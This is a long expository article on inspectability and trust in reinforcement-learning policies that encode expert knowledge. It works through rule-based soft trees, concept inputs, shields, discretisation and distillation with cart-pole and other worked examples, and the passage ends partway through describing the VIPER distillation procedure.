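# Inspectability and User Trust in Reinforcement Learning Policies with Encoded Expert Knowledge

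## Learned policies and the expert knowledge put into them

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and collecting a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation it can meet. Most recent policies are neural networks, which work well but are very hard for people to read. Engineers often add expert knowledge about the task as rules, named concepts or limits on what the agent may do. They commonly claim that people can inspect the resulting policy and can therefore trust it. That claim has several steps, and telling them apart takes some technical background.

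### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives a number for each step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

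Balancing a pole on a cart is a small standard task that shows how states, actions and rewards work together. A free hinge joins the pole to the cart, and the agent has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart. In the version that the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page documents, the state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent can push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step. The attempt, or episode, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so a perfect score is 500. The reward measures how long the pole stayed up but gives no information about how to balance it.

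A policy, written π, can be a fixed choice of action in each state or a set of probabilities over the actions. Its quality is the expected value of its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example in which γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

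There are two common ways to improve a policy. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate, in the form given by Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the difference between the agent's new estimate and its old one, and α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. In cart-pole, a push that makes the pole impossible to save leads to a low-value state, and over many updates that low value spreads back to the earlier pushes that caused the problem. Policy-gradient methods instead change the policy directly, treating it as a formula with adjustable numbers and shifting those numbers in whatever direction raises the expected return. Neither method produces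 a statement of why an action is good.

### Why a neural network is hard to read

Cart-pole states are continuous, so no table can list them all, and a neural network usually replaces the table. A network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) uses a cart-pole policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which is tiny by current standards. With the four state numbers as inputs and one output for each push, a network of that size has 4,610 adjustable numbers.

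Anyone can print all 4,610 of the policy's weights, but no single weight represents "push left when the pole leans left". That behaviour comes from most of the weights together, and each weight's contribution changes from state to state. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists this opacity first among the weaknesses of deep reinforcement learning. It also cautions that size matters, since a person could follow a network with only a few hidden units by hand but could not follow an enormous decision tree.

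A decision tree represents a policy as yes-or-no tests, such as whether the pole leans right. Each answer leads to another test or an action. A reader can find the action a small tree gives for a state by starting at the top and following the answers down.

### Three places for expert knowledge

One place is the shape of the policy itself. Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, turn a person's if-then rules into a tree-shaped neural network. Their worked example for cart-pole is a single rule: when the cart is right of centre move left, and otherwise move right. The rule becomes one node with a weight for each of the four state numbers and a threshold c. The weights w are [1, 0, 0, 0], since only position matters to the rule, and the threshold is 0. In place of a hard yes or no the node computes a degree of truth,

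D = σ( α (w · x − c) )

where x is the state, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α (a different α from the one in Q-learning) sets how sharp the test is. With α at 1 and the cart at position 2, D comes to 0.88, and the agent pushes left with probability 0.88. It can act on the expert's rule from the first step. Policy-gradient training then adjusts the weights, the threshold and α, and the tree can grow new nodes where the old ones prove too coarse.

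Experts can also put knowledge into the concepts that the policy receives. In cart-pole, an expert knows that four quantities matter: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. *LICORICE* (2024) uses these four as its named concepts when the input is a stream of images. In one set-up, a vision-language model estimates them from the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show speed. Raman and colleagues convert the four numbers into 12 yes-or-no concepts, using two thresholds each for position and angle and four each for the two velocities. One part of their system predicts the concepts from the state, and a second part picks the action from the concepts alone, so it must treat two states with the same answers in the same way. In their main comparison, the policy receives a quarter of the available concepts. For cart-pole that means three concepts,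 which give at most eight combinations of answers. Practitioners have mostly chosen such concepts by hand, which takes expertise and many rounds of retraining. Raman and colleagues contribute an algorithm that chooses them.

Limits on behaviour act on the policy's output and leave its form and inputs unchanged. In *Safety through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) use a common-sense rule about cart-pole: once the pole has tipped more than 3 degrees and is still falling, moving the cart away from the side it is tipping towards can only make things worse. They put a shield between the policy and the cart that checks each action and replaces a forbidden push with a push the other way. The shielded agent settled on the best behaviour within 200 episodes, while an ordinary Q-learning agent had not done so after 500.

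That shield is a rule written by hand. Other shields are computed, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two inputs: a formal specification of allowed behaviour and a model of the environment used to work out where an action might lead. A penalty is a softer limit that discourages an action by reducing the reward but leaves the action possible.

Developers can also apply the same expert knowledge at different stages. *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) tests one set of rules about when an agent may grasp, drop or open something in three ways: as a check on the finished policy, as a check during training as well, and as rules for the network to learn. The two external checks prevent the agent from taking such an action unless its preconditions hold, but a network that has only learned the rules can still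 break them.

Engineers give three main reasons for putting expert knowledge into learned policies. The first is faster or better learning. On a maze task where an unaided agent succeeded 88.8 percent of the time, Oswald and colleagues reached 98.2 percent by applying their rules throughout training. The second is safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shielded simulated car never hit a wall while it learned, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the run. The third is acceptance. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) write in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* that black-box policies hurt trustworthiness and social acceptance.

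### The argument from encoded knowledge to trust

It is easy to measure whether an agent learns faster or crashes less. Acceptance needs a longer argument, and Veronese and colleagues compress it into half a sentence when they write that combining logical rules with a neural learner "enhances interpretability and trustworthiness". Spelled out, it runs:

1. Encoding expert knowledge makes a policy inspectable.
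2. People who inspect the policy find its faults.
3. Their trust follows what they find.

Therefore encoding expert knowledge produces trust that the policy deserves.

A policy is inspectable here if a given reader, with given time and tools, can learn from the policy itself what it will do and why. Many papers treat inspectability as a design goal. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers, 54 of which learn an "inherently understandable" policy, one whose decisions a person can explain by looking at it. Twelve of those use rules and ten use decision trees. Another 34 papers fit a readable approximation to a policy that stays opaque. Raman and colleagues list interpretability as a built-in property of concept-based policies.

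In the work of Veronese and colleagues, rules steer which actions the agent tries during training and adjust its Q-values. The rules' influence shrinks as training goes on, and the final policy is still a deep network. So the first premise has to cover four quite different kinds of policy: those made of rules, those that receive named concepts, those behind a shield, and those that rules helped to train.

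*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* makes the fullest case for the second premise. It argues that people can examine a transparent system before it is deployed and check that its decisions rest on meaningful relations rather than accidental features of the training data. Engineers can also debug and correct such a system more easily. Raman and colleagues add that a person can trace a bad decision to a wrongly predicted concept and correct that concept while the system runs.

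Silva and Gombolay's cart-pole rule shows how inspection is supposed to work. Its weights, [1, 0, 0, 0], are zero for the pole's angle and angular velocity. A reader who knows the task can see immediately, without running the policy, that a rule for balancing a pole doesn't use any information about the pole. The same reader would not be able to spot this fault by looking through 4,610 network weights.

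The third premise concerns the reader's trust, meaning a willingness to depend on the system when something is at stake. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that effective explanations can significantly improve both trust and debugging. The 2021 survey says only that explainable systems would "arguably" be more trustworthy, and it notes that trust also depends on factors that have little to do with understanding, such as a person's goals and appetite for risk. The argument, however, depends on trust matching the system's trustworthiness, its actual fitness for the task, so trust must be able to fall as well as rise. Someone who has noticed that the rule ignores the pole ought to trust the controller less, while someone who has looked hard and found nothing wrong may reasonably trust it more.

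### The rival case: guarantees and tests

Trust in a policy could instead rest on what engineers can prove or measure about its behaviour, without anyone having to read the policy. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) survey this approach for robots in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. They also start from the problem that neural-network policies are hard to interpret and fail in unfamiliar conditions, but they look for the remedy in methods that software engineers developed for safety-critical programs.

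The first step is to write the required behaviour in a formal language. For cart-pole, a specification might require that the pole's angle always stay within 12 degrees and the cart's position within 2.4 units. Verification then tries to prove that the policy satisfies the specification. Model checking, the classic technique, explores every possible run of a discrete model of the system and either confirms that the specification holds or finds a run that violates it. Falsification is a weaker method that searches for a single violation. It is good at finding bugs, but failing to find one does not prove that the policy satisfies the specification. A shield can also enforce the specification while the system runs, whatever action the policy proposes.

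*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) tested a shield on cart-pole and other control tasks. At the end of training, the learned policy was still unsafe by itself because it had been optimized for reward at the expense of safety, but the shield prevented all violations. Someone who inspected only the policy would have been right to reject it. The rival view is that this verdict is irrelevant, because people depend on the policy and the shield together.

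According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), shields provide hard safety, meaning no violations in theory, but often rely on extra knowledge: a model of how the environment behaves, a set of states already established as safe, or an outside supervisor. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* adds that engineers often have to simplify the environment before they can compute a shield, and that doing so without losing the safety guarantee takes considerable skill.

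The rival case also assumes that the specification states what people want, that the model resembles the real environment closely enough, and that the proof or tests cover the situations that will come up. Cart-pole is simple enough to show how the first assumption can fail. Politowicz and colleagues also ran a shield that a program had computed in advance from a formal safety definition. It performed poorly, in part because the definition covered the pole's angle but not the cart's position.

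## What it means for a policy to be inspectable

Whether someone can inspect a policy depends on who they are, what they want to find out and how long they have. Silva and Gombolay's cart-pole rule, for example, has weights of [1, 0, 0, 0]. A control engineer who knows the order of the four inputs can see in a few seconds that the rule ignores the pole. Someone who doesn't know the order can't tell what the one and the three zeros refer to. Even the engineer can't tell from the weights how many steps the pole will stay up, because that also depends on the physics of the cart.

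Whether a policy is inspectable depends on who is reading it, for what purpose, and how much time they have. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and argued that they should define the term first. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, expect the definition to change with the domain. Some healthcare models have to be small enough for a practitioner to memorize, but using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier easier to understand.

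People also inspect models for different purposes. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a computer model. The attorney may want to check that the model calculated the score correctly, or to argue that a small change in the client's details would have changed it, and can do either without understanding the whole model.

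### Explaining, verifying and editing

An explanation produced after the fact is separate from the policy. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses the actions and a second model puts the strategy into words. Its developers trained the second model to match explanations from human players, so its output could sound plausible without describing how the first model decides. Rudin and colleagues point out that when such an explanation looks wrong, the reader can't easily tell whether the fault lies in the explanation or in the model.

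A readable copy of a policy may not show how the system acts unless engineers run the copy instead of the original. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) made several such copies of neural-network policies. One network steered a simulated lunar lander. Their decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78 percent of states but earned only 45.6 percent of its return. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each action, agreed with the network less often (73 percent) but earned almost twice the tree's return. Reading either copy would show how that copy lands, which is quite different from how the network lands.

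A program can verify a policy without anyone reading it, although a person still has to decide what to check. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The full game has about 22,500 states. The program calculates that the best possible policy wins with probability 0.6314, and it outputs that policy as a list of the choices made in each state. It can then calculate other properties of the policy. For example, the policy collects all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy optimized only for collecting cherries.

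Being able to edit a policy is also different from understanding it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turned neural networks into short Python programs. One program played the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine is supposed to rescue divers but earns its reward for killing enemies. The program rescued at least one diver in only 18.6 percent of cases. The researchers added one line that sends the submarine up whenever a diver's horizontal position is above zero, and the figure rose to 98.5 percent. Because that line runs before everything else, its author didn't need to understand any of the 32 nodes below it. The researchers did have to do some reading to edit their Pong program, in which they replaced the height of the opponent's paddle with the height of the ball in one of its six tests.

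### Working out one action and reading the whole policy

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this definition, and meets it for decision trees by limiting their depth. Lipton noted that the definition covers two different abilities. Working out a single output gets harder as that output requires more computation, while understanding the whole model gets harder as its total size grows.

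A decision tree can be easy to check for one action but hard to read in full, because finding one action means following only one path. In a balanced tree for cart-pole with 20 layers of tests, finding the action for a given state takes 20 comparisons, which a person could do in a few minutes. The tree also has 1,048,576 leaves (the end points that hold the actions), and reading them at one per second would take about twelve days without a break.

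A neural network for the same task with two hidden layers of four units each has 50 adjustable numbers, which fit on an index card. Checking one action by hand takes 40 multiplications, 40 additions and a few comparisons, which is slower and more error-prone than following the tree, but the network is far shorter to read through. Lipton had this kind of case in mind when denying that trees are intrinsically interpretable and suggesting that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact network.

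The network may not be easier to understand. A person can read all 50 numbers and still not know what the network does when the pole leans left. Length alone determines whether someone can read a whole policy, but not whether they will understand it.

A depth limit can also keep each decision easy to check but still allow a tree that few people would read to the end. A limit of five layers of tests allows at most 32 leaves, while a limit of ten allows up to 1,024.

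Lipton wrote mainly about models that make one-off predictions and set aside the complication that a policy acts repeatedly. A full episode of cart-pole has 500 steps, so a reader who wants to follow it by hand must work through the policy 500 times. The reader must also work out where each push sends the cart, and the policy contains no information about that.

### Measuring readability without readers

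Studies with people are slow and expensive. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) lists defining and measuring a policy's interpretability without such studies as one of the field's open questions. Some researchers have replaced human readers with a language model and scored how well it predicts another model's outputs from an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these language models can make predictions without using the explanations, in which case a correct prediction is not evidence that the explanation communicated anything.

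In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measured the policies themselves. They started with neural-network experts that others had already trained on 16 tasks, ranging from cart-pole to simulated robots and Atari games. They then distilled these experts by training simpler policies to imitate them. The simpler policies were linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests can combine several variables) and small neural networks. With different sizes and many repetitions, this produced about 40,000 policies, only about 400 of which played Atari games.

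The next step was to "unfold" each policy. A program normally runs a trained policy by loading a file and calling a prediction function, which hides all the arithmetic. Unfolding writes the arithmetic out as plain Python, one operation after another. The paper prints an example for the mountain-car task, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, the unfolded linear policy computes three scores:

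push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

no push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

It then takes the action with the highest score. If the car is near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, and rolling right at v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. If the car is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. A reader with a calculator can discover in a few minutes that, near the valley floor, the policy mostly pushes the way the car is already rolling, as a driver would to rock a car out of a ditch.

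Kohler and colleagues ran the unfolded policies on the same processors and measured the average time to compute an action, as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand. They also measured each policy's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

Unfolding mattered a great deal. Before unfolding, policies of the same kind got nearly the same scores even when one had many times more parameters than another. This contradicts earlier user studies, in which a tree's size affected how interpretable people found it. Timings from the group's 2024 paper suggest why. Trees with 64 tests took 79 microseconds per action as Python programs and 236 microseconds inside a standard machine-learning library. The software caused this threefold difference, which a person reading the tree would not notice.

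Among the unfolded policies, trees did better than networks on time, but networks could do better on size when the number of parameters was similar, much as Lipton predicted. No kind of policy offered the best balance of readability and reward on every task. A small network did best on the lunar lander, and a tree on Pong.

More readable policies didn't always get less reward, either. On the lunar lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and only sufficiently simple policies solved Pong. But none of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 variables. The number of state variables was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy took to compute.

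Kohler and colleagues support using these measurements as stand-ins for human effort with two findings. Their rankings resemble those of earlier user studies, and a verification program took less time on the networks that scored as more readable. The second finding is weak evidence about people, because computing time, file size and verification time all tend to grow with the size of the network. They would therefore correlate whether or not anybody could read the network.

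Slack and colleagues had tested a similar measure, the number of operations a model performs on a given input, by asking 1,000 participants to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. Of the 930 who passed a basic check and said they had tried, 77 percent got the tree's output right, 64 percent the regression's and 60 percent the network's, where guessing would give 50 percent. When the input changed slightly, 77 percent were still right about the tree, but answers about the network were no better than guesses. Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, so the count is a reasonable guide to effort. It was a poorer guide to mistakes, since trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose.

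### What the measurements leave out

Slack and colleagues named their inputs a, b and c so that participants couldn't use knowledge of the subject. This tested calculation cleanly, but it excluded the knowledge an expert would bring to a real policy. Measuring computing time also leaves out that knowledge. If an engineer renames "vertical speed" to "x4" throughout a program, the program runs just as fast, and it even gets a better size score if size is measured by counting characters in the source code.

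A decision tree from Qian and colleagues shows how much feature names matter. It plays Ms. Pac-Man using 16 features that a neural network extracted from the screen, labelled F1 to F16. In their worked example, F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08, so the tree chooses action 7. Anyone can follow that path without error and still learn nothing about ghosts, pellets or walls. When the researchers had a language model describe the decision in words, the description only stated that F13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs. They acknowledge that their features lack semantic meaning.

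The other tree controls the lunar lander, and its tests use physical quantities. In the worked example, the craft is descending faster than two thresholds and is hardly rotating, so the tree fires the main engine. A reader who knows nothing about machine learning can judge whether that is sensible. This path and the one through the first tree have three tests each, so a count of operations would treat them as equal. Both printed trees stop at depth three for legibility, but the reported scores belong to the full trees, so a reader of the printed version is inspecting a different policy from the one that was scored.

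The Ms. Pac-Man tree lacks a separate property that Lipton calls decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A model with anonymous features does not meet this requirement, however small it is.

Good vocabulary can also make a policy shorter. Volk and colleagues' default decision tree for playing the orchard game had 15 layers, which they call "not particularly helpful". They then supplied tests by hand, such as whether one kind of fruit has the most pieces left, and had a program search for any good policy that fits in a small tree. Within a minute it found one that amounts to picking whichever fruit is most plentiful. The expert's concept was needed to state this simple strategy, and the search was needed because the original policy had made arbitrary choices between equally good moves, which no vocabulary would have compressed.

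Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, still measure interpretability by the number of leaves. They distil networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then prune them. Their most successful method runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, removes the least-visited nodes and keeps the cut only if the reward stays above a set minimum. On cart-pole, a late step reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without loss. On a version of the lunar lander, a tree with 116 leaves kept 52 percent of the original network's reward, and after further pruning to 32 leaves it kept 78 percent, although rewards varied widely between episodes.

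The reward check exists because some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but it can only protect those that matter during the test episodes. A branch for an emergency that never came up in testing would look unnecessary, even though a safety inspector might care about it more than any other.

Ringer and Tokic question whether the number of leaves is a sufficient measure. They note that people may find a larger tree more readable if its attributes are clear, and say that user studies are still necessary. The field therefore has reasonable measures of how much there is to read in a policy, but much less evidence about how well people understand it.

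### Which part of the system is open

Expert knowledge can make one part of a system readable while the rest stays opaque. When the rules are the policy, as in Silva and Gombolay's tree, a reader can follow how it makes a decision, unless training adds so many nodes that the tree becomes too large to follow.

When a policy's inputs are named concepts, the reader can see what it receives. The cart-pole policies of Raman and colleagues are an extreme case, with only three concepts. Anyone could run such a policy on all eight combinations of true and false and write down what it does, even if a neural network picks the action. But this record doesn't show how another part of the system decides whether each concept is true. If the pole is leaning left and the system concludes that it isn't, the record won't reveal the mistake.

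A shield shows the reader less of the policy. A reader of the rule that Politowicz and colleagues wrote for cart-pole can learn which pushes the shield will block once the pole is tipping over, but not what the policy will do while the pole is nearly upright, which is where a good controller should keep it most of the time. If a program computes the shield, the reader also has to examine the specification and the model of the environment that the program used.

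Other methods make the task readable instead of the policy. Saulières reviews methods that do this for the reward, the transition function or the state space, including tree-shaped reward models. This can help find faults. Someone who read Seaquest's reward function would see that it gives no reward for rescuing divers and could predict that the agent would neglect them. But they could not learn from it that the trained program would still save a diver in 18.6 percent of cases, or in which situations it would do so.

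## Expert rules as the shape of the policy

An expert's rules make a policy readable only if the finished policy still follows them. Silva and Gombolay's ProLoNets (propositional logic nets), the method behind their cart-pole rule, are a good test case. They build a person's rules into the policy and then let reinforcement learning change every number in them.

### From an if-then rule to a soft tree

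Policy-gradient training estimates how the expected return would change if each parameter in the policy moved slightly. An ordinary if-then rule provides almost no information for this estimate. If the rule is to push left whenever the cart is right of centre, moving the threshold from 0 to 0.001 changes the action only when the cart is between those two positions.

ProLoNets avoid this problem by using a degree of truth, D = σ( α (w · x − c) ), which changes smoothly with the weights w, the threshold c and the sharpness α. Each leaf holds one weight per action. For the rule "right of centre, move left; otherwise, move right", the leaves are [1, 0] for left and [0, 1] for right.

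Take the state [2, 1, 0, 3]. The cart is 2 units right of centre and moving right, and the pole is upright but swinging quickly to the right. Only the position has a non-zero weight, so w · x − c is 2 and, with α at 1, D is 0.88 as before. The tree multiplies each leaf by the probability of reaching it and adds the results:

0.88 × [1, 0] + 0.12 × [0, 1] = [0.88, 0.12]

These are the probabilities of pushing left and right. Silva and Gombolay's general definition also passes the totals through a softmax, a function that turns any set of scores into probabilities. Their worked example skips that step. Applying it would lower the probability of pushing left to 0.68.

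Pushing left is a poor choice in this state, because it makes a pole that is swinging right fall faster.

An expert with several rules arranges them as a tree, and the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of the answers along its path. If two tests have truth values of 0.9 and 0.8, the leaf that needs both to be true gets a weight of 0.72, and other leaves supply the remaining 0.28. Someone who follows only the most likely path therefore misses more than a quarter of the decision.

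The soft policy also differs from the expert's rule before any training. A cart at position 0.1 is right of centre, so the expert's rule is to push left. With α at 1, D is only 0.52, which is close to even odds. With α at 50, it would be 0.99. Lower values of α make the agent try more varied actions, and Silva and Gombolay start α at 1 in every task.

Starting from rules can help a great deal. Silva and Gombolay wrote a fuller set for cart-pole, with nine tests, and without training its longest attempt lasted about 80 of the 500 steps. They also wrote rules for full games of StarCraft II, a strategy game they reduced to 193 state values and 44 actions. The untrained rules beat the easiest built-in opponent in 14.1 percent of games, and the trained policy beat it every time. Against the "hard" opponent, training raised the win rate from 10.7 to 26 percent. The other agents in the comparison,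 including two that used the same rules in other ways, never won a game.

### Growing new branches

A small set of rules has few parameters to train, so Silva and Gombolay let the tree grow. The agent keeps two copies of the tree. One has the expert's structure, and the other is one level deeper, with a random test and two random leaves in place of each original leaf. The agent acts with the shallower copy, and training updates both after every episode.

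The program then compares the entropy of the leaves, which is highest when a leaf gives every action the same weight. It adds a new test to the shallower tree if the old leaf's entropy exceeds the combined entropy of the two new leaves by more than 0.1. For example, an old leaf of [0.5, 0.5], which weights left and right equally, has an entropy of 0.69. If the deeper copy has learned a test with leaves of [0.95, 0.05] and [0.05, 0.95], their entropies are 0.20 each, and the tree grows. The leaves in the paper's own illustration, [0.9, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.9], have entropies of 0.33 each and would narrowly miss that margin.

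The new test starts from random numbers, so no expert chose what it checks. On the lunar lander, Silva and Gombolay report a cumulative reward of 86,000 with these added branches and 49,000 without them. A tree whose tests all started from random numbers reached 55,000. In a StarCraft II exercise in which three units hunt for enemies, the added branches hardly mattered (8,900 against 8,800), but the fully random tree failed completely. How much of a trained policy's success comes from the expert's rules therefore varies by task and can't be determined from the final score.

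### Rules from people who were not experts

Silva and Gombolay also asked 15 people to write rules for two drones in a simulated wildfire. The drones had to stay as close as possible to two moving fires on a 500-by-500 grid. Each drone could move in four directions and received six numbers describing where the fires were and whether it was the closer drone to each.

The participants first described a strategy aloud, then built it on screen from ready-made tests (such as "If Fire 1 is to my west") and actions. The session took about 45 minutes. The participants were 21 to 29 years old and mostly computer science students, so they were new to the task but probably not to if-then logic. Their experience with robots and strategy games made no difference to how useful their rules were.

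The reward was minus the distance to the fires, so the best possible score was zero. Before training, the participants' policies had a median score of −23, compared with −87 for random trees. Training improved the participants' policies significantly, to a median of −7.9, and raised the random trees' median to −52. The typical participant's rules therefore scored better before training than the typical random tree did after it.

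The improvement was uneven. After training, the middle half of the participants' scores spanned 29 points. Since no score could exceed zero, about a quarter of the trained policies must have scored −29 or worse, which is worse than the median score before training.

People's rules can also contain mistakes. One participant, summarising the strategy afterwards, said to move towards fires to the north, south and east, but to move east for a fire to the west. The participant may have built the correct version on screen. If not, training could have corrected the mistake, worked around it with a new branch or left it in place. The study doesn't show which of these happened, because the researchers measured reward and trained the policies after the participants had finished. They didn't ask the participants whether they recognised the results.

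### What the rules still describe after training

Silva and Gombolay write that finished policies "are not rehashes of the originals". On three tasks, they used mean squared difference to measure how far the weights, thresholds and leaf values had moved from where they started. These values kept changing as training went on.

This measures how much the parameters change, which is a poor guide to how much their meaning changes. If training doubles a node's weights and its threshold, the difference is large, but the test keeps the same boundary and only becomes sharper. A tiny difference can also change the preferred action, as when a leaf goes from [0.51, 0.49] to [0.49, 0.51].

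Changes to the weights make the expert's wording inaccurate most quickly. Suppose training produces a cart-pole node with weights of [0.3, 0.4, 2.0, 1.5] and a threshold of 0.1, where "true" means push right. The node tests whether 0.3 times the cart's position, plus 0.4 times its velocity, plus 2 times the pole's angle, plus 1.5 times its angular velocity, is more than 0.1. This could be a much better test than "is the cart right of centre?", but those words no longer describe it. A reader can still work it out by hand, though understanding nine such tests together would be far harder.

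Smaller rule sets seem to survive training better. In the full StarCraft II game, Silva and Gombolay found that trees with fewer nodes stayed closer to the expert's starting policy and still improved, while trees with too many often deteriorated quickly. A high score is weak evidence that the rules survived, since training on cart-pole also overcame mistakes that the researchers had deliberately put in the rules.

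Engineers can preserve the expert's tests by freezing them during training. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) describes work on autonomous driving by Likmeta and colleagues, who used expert knowledge to fix the tree's tests and trained only the values in its leaves. The tests keep their original meaning, but training cannot repair a bad one. For example, a leaf under the cart-pole test for "right of centre" would use the same values for a falling pole and an upright one, however long the tree was trained.

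### Turning a soft tree back into a readable one

Another option is to train the soft tree freely and simplify it afterwards. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, identify two obstacles to reading a soft tree: each test mixes several features, and each answer is a matter of degree. Their remedy is discretisation, which works on one node at a time:

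1. Keep the feature with the largest weight and drop the others.
2. Divide the threshold by that weight, so that it applies to the feature's raw value.
3. Replace the degree of truth with a plain yes or no.
4. In each leaf, keep only the action with the largest weight.

Applied to the node with weights of [0.3, 0.4, 2.0, 1.5], this keeps the pole's angle and sets its threshold at 0.1 ÷ 2, or 0.05 radians. The new rule is to push right if the pole leans more than about 3 degrees to the right. It is easy to read, but it can give a different answer. If the cart is still and centred, and the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right but is swinging back at 0.3 radians per second, the soft test comes to

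σ( 2 × 0.1 − 1.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 ) = σ( −0.35 ) = 0.41

The soft policy therefore favours pushing left, since the pole is already on its way back. The discretised policy always pushes right.

Silva and colleagues started these trees without expert rules, but a trained ProLoNet has the same kind of node and would need the same treatment. They also tried rule lists, trees in which every "yes" leads straight to an action. They reported these average rewards, where higher is better.

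| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Soft tree, discretised | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Soft rule list, discretised | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary tree copying the best policy | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

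Discretising the tree barely lowered its score on cart-pole, but on the lunar lander the score fell from 97.9 to −88. The usual standard for solving the lander task is 200, so even the soft tree had not solved it. Silva and colleagues call their discretised trees competitive with the best neural network on these two tasks. That is fair for cart-pole but hard to defend for the lander, where the network scored 87.7. Their discretised trees compare better with ordinary trees that copied the best policy's actions, which did worse than either discretised version on both tasks.

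The wildfire tree shows how useful discretisation can be when little is lost. It never moves a drone south or east. It checks only how far the fires are to the north and west, because the simulated fires always spread from southeast to northwest. A reader could predict from the tree, but not from its score of −36.4, that these drones would lose track of a fire that spread south. Silva and colleagues also found that people worked out actions faster with a discretised tree than with a simplified network.

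Later results suggest the loss is hard to predict. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, repeated the procedure with their own soft trees. On cart-pole, where Silva and colleagues had lost half a point, the average reward fell from 500 to 128. On a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, it fell from −310 to −1,343.

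Engineers who have discretised a tree must therefore choose which version to run. If they run the soft tree but show people the discrete one, the policy people inspect may act quite differently from the one in use. Running the discrete tree lets people see exactly how the policy chooses, but the lander's good score was achieved by the soft tree.

### Distillation and fidelity

Discretisation needs a policy that is already shaped like a tree, but distillation can start from any policy because it trains a simpler "student" to imitate a "teacher". *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) notes that distillation is especially useful when the desired kind of policy is hard to train from scratch.

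The best-known method for trees is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to tasks with several agents, sets out the procedure:

1. Run the current tree and record the states that it reaches.
2. Look up what the teacher network would do in those states, and add the answers to a growing dataset.
3. Draw training examples from the dataset, favouring states in which a bad action would be costly.
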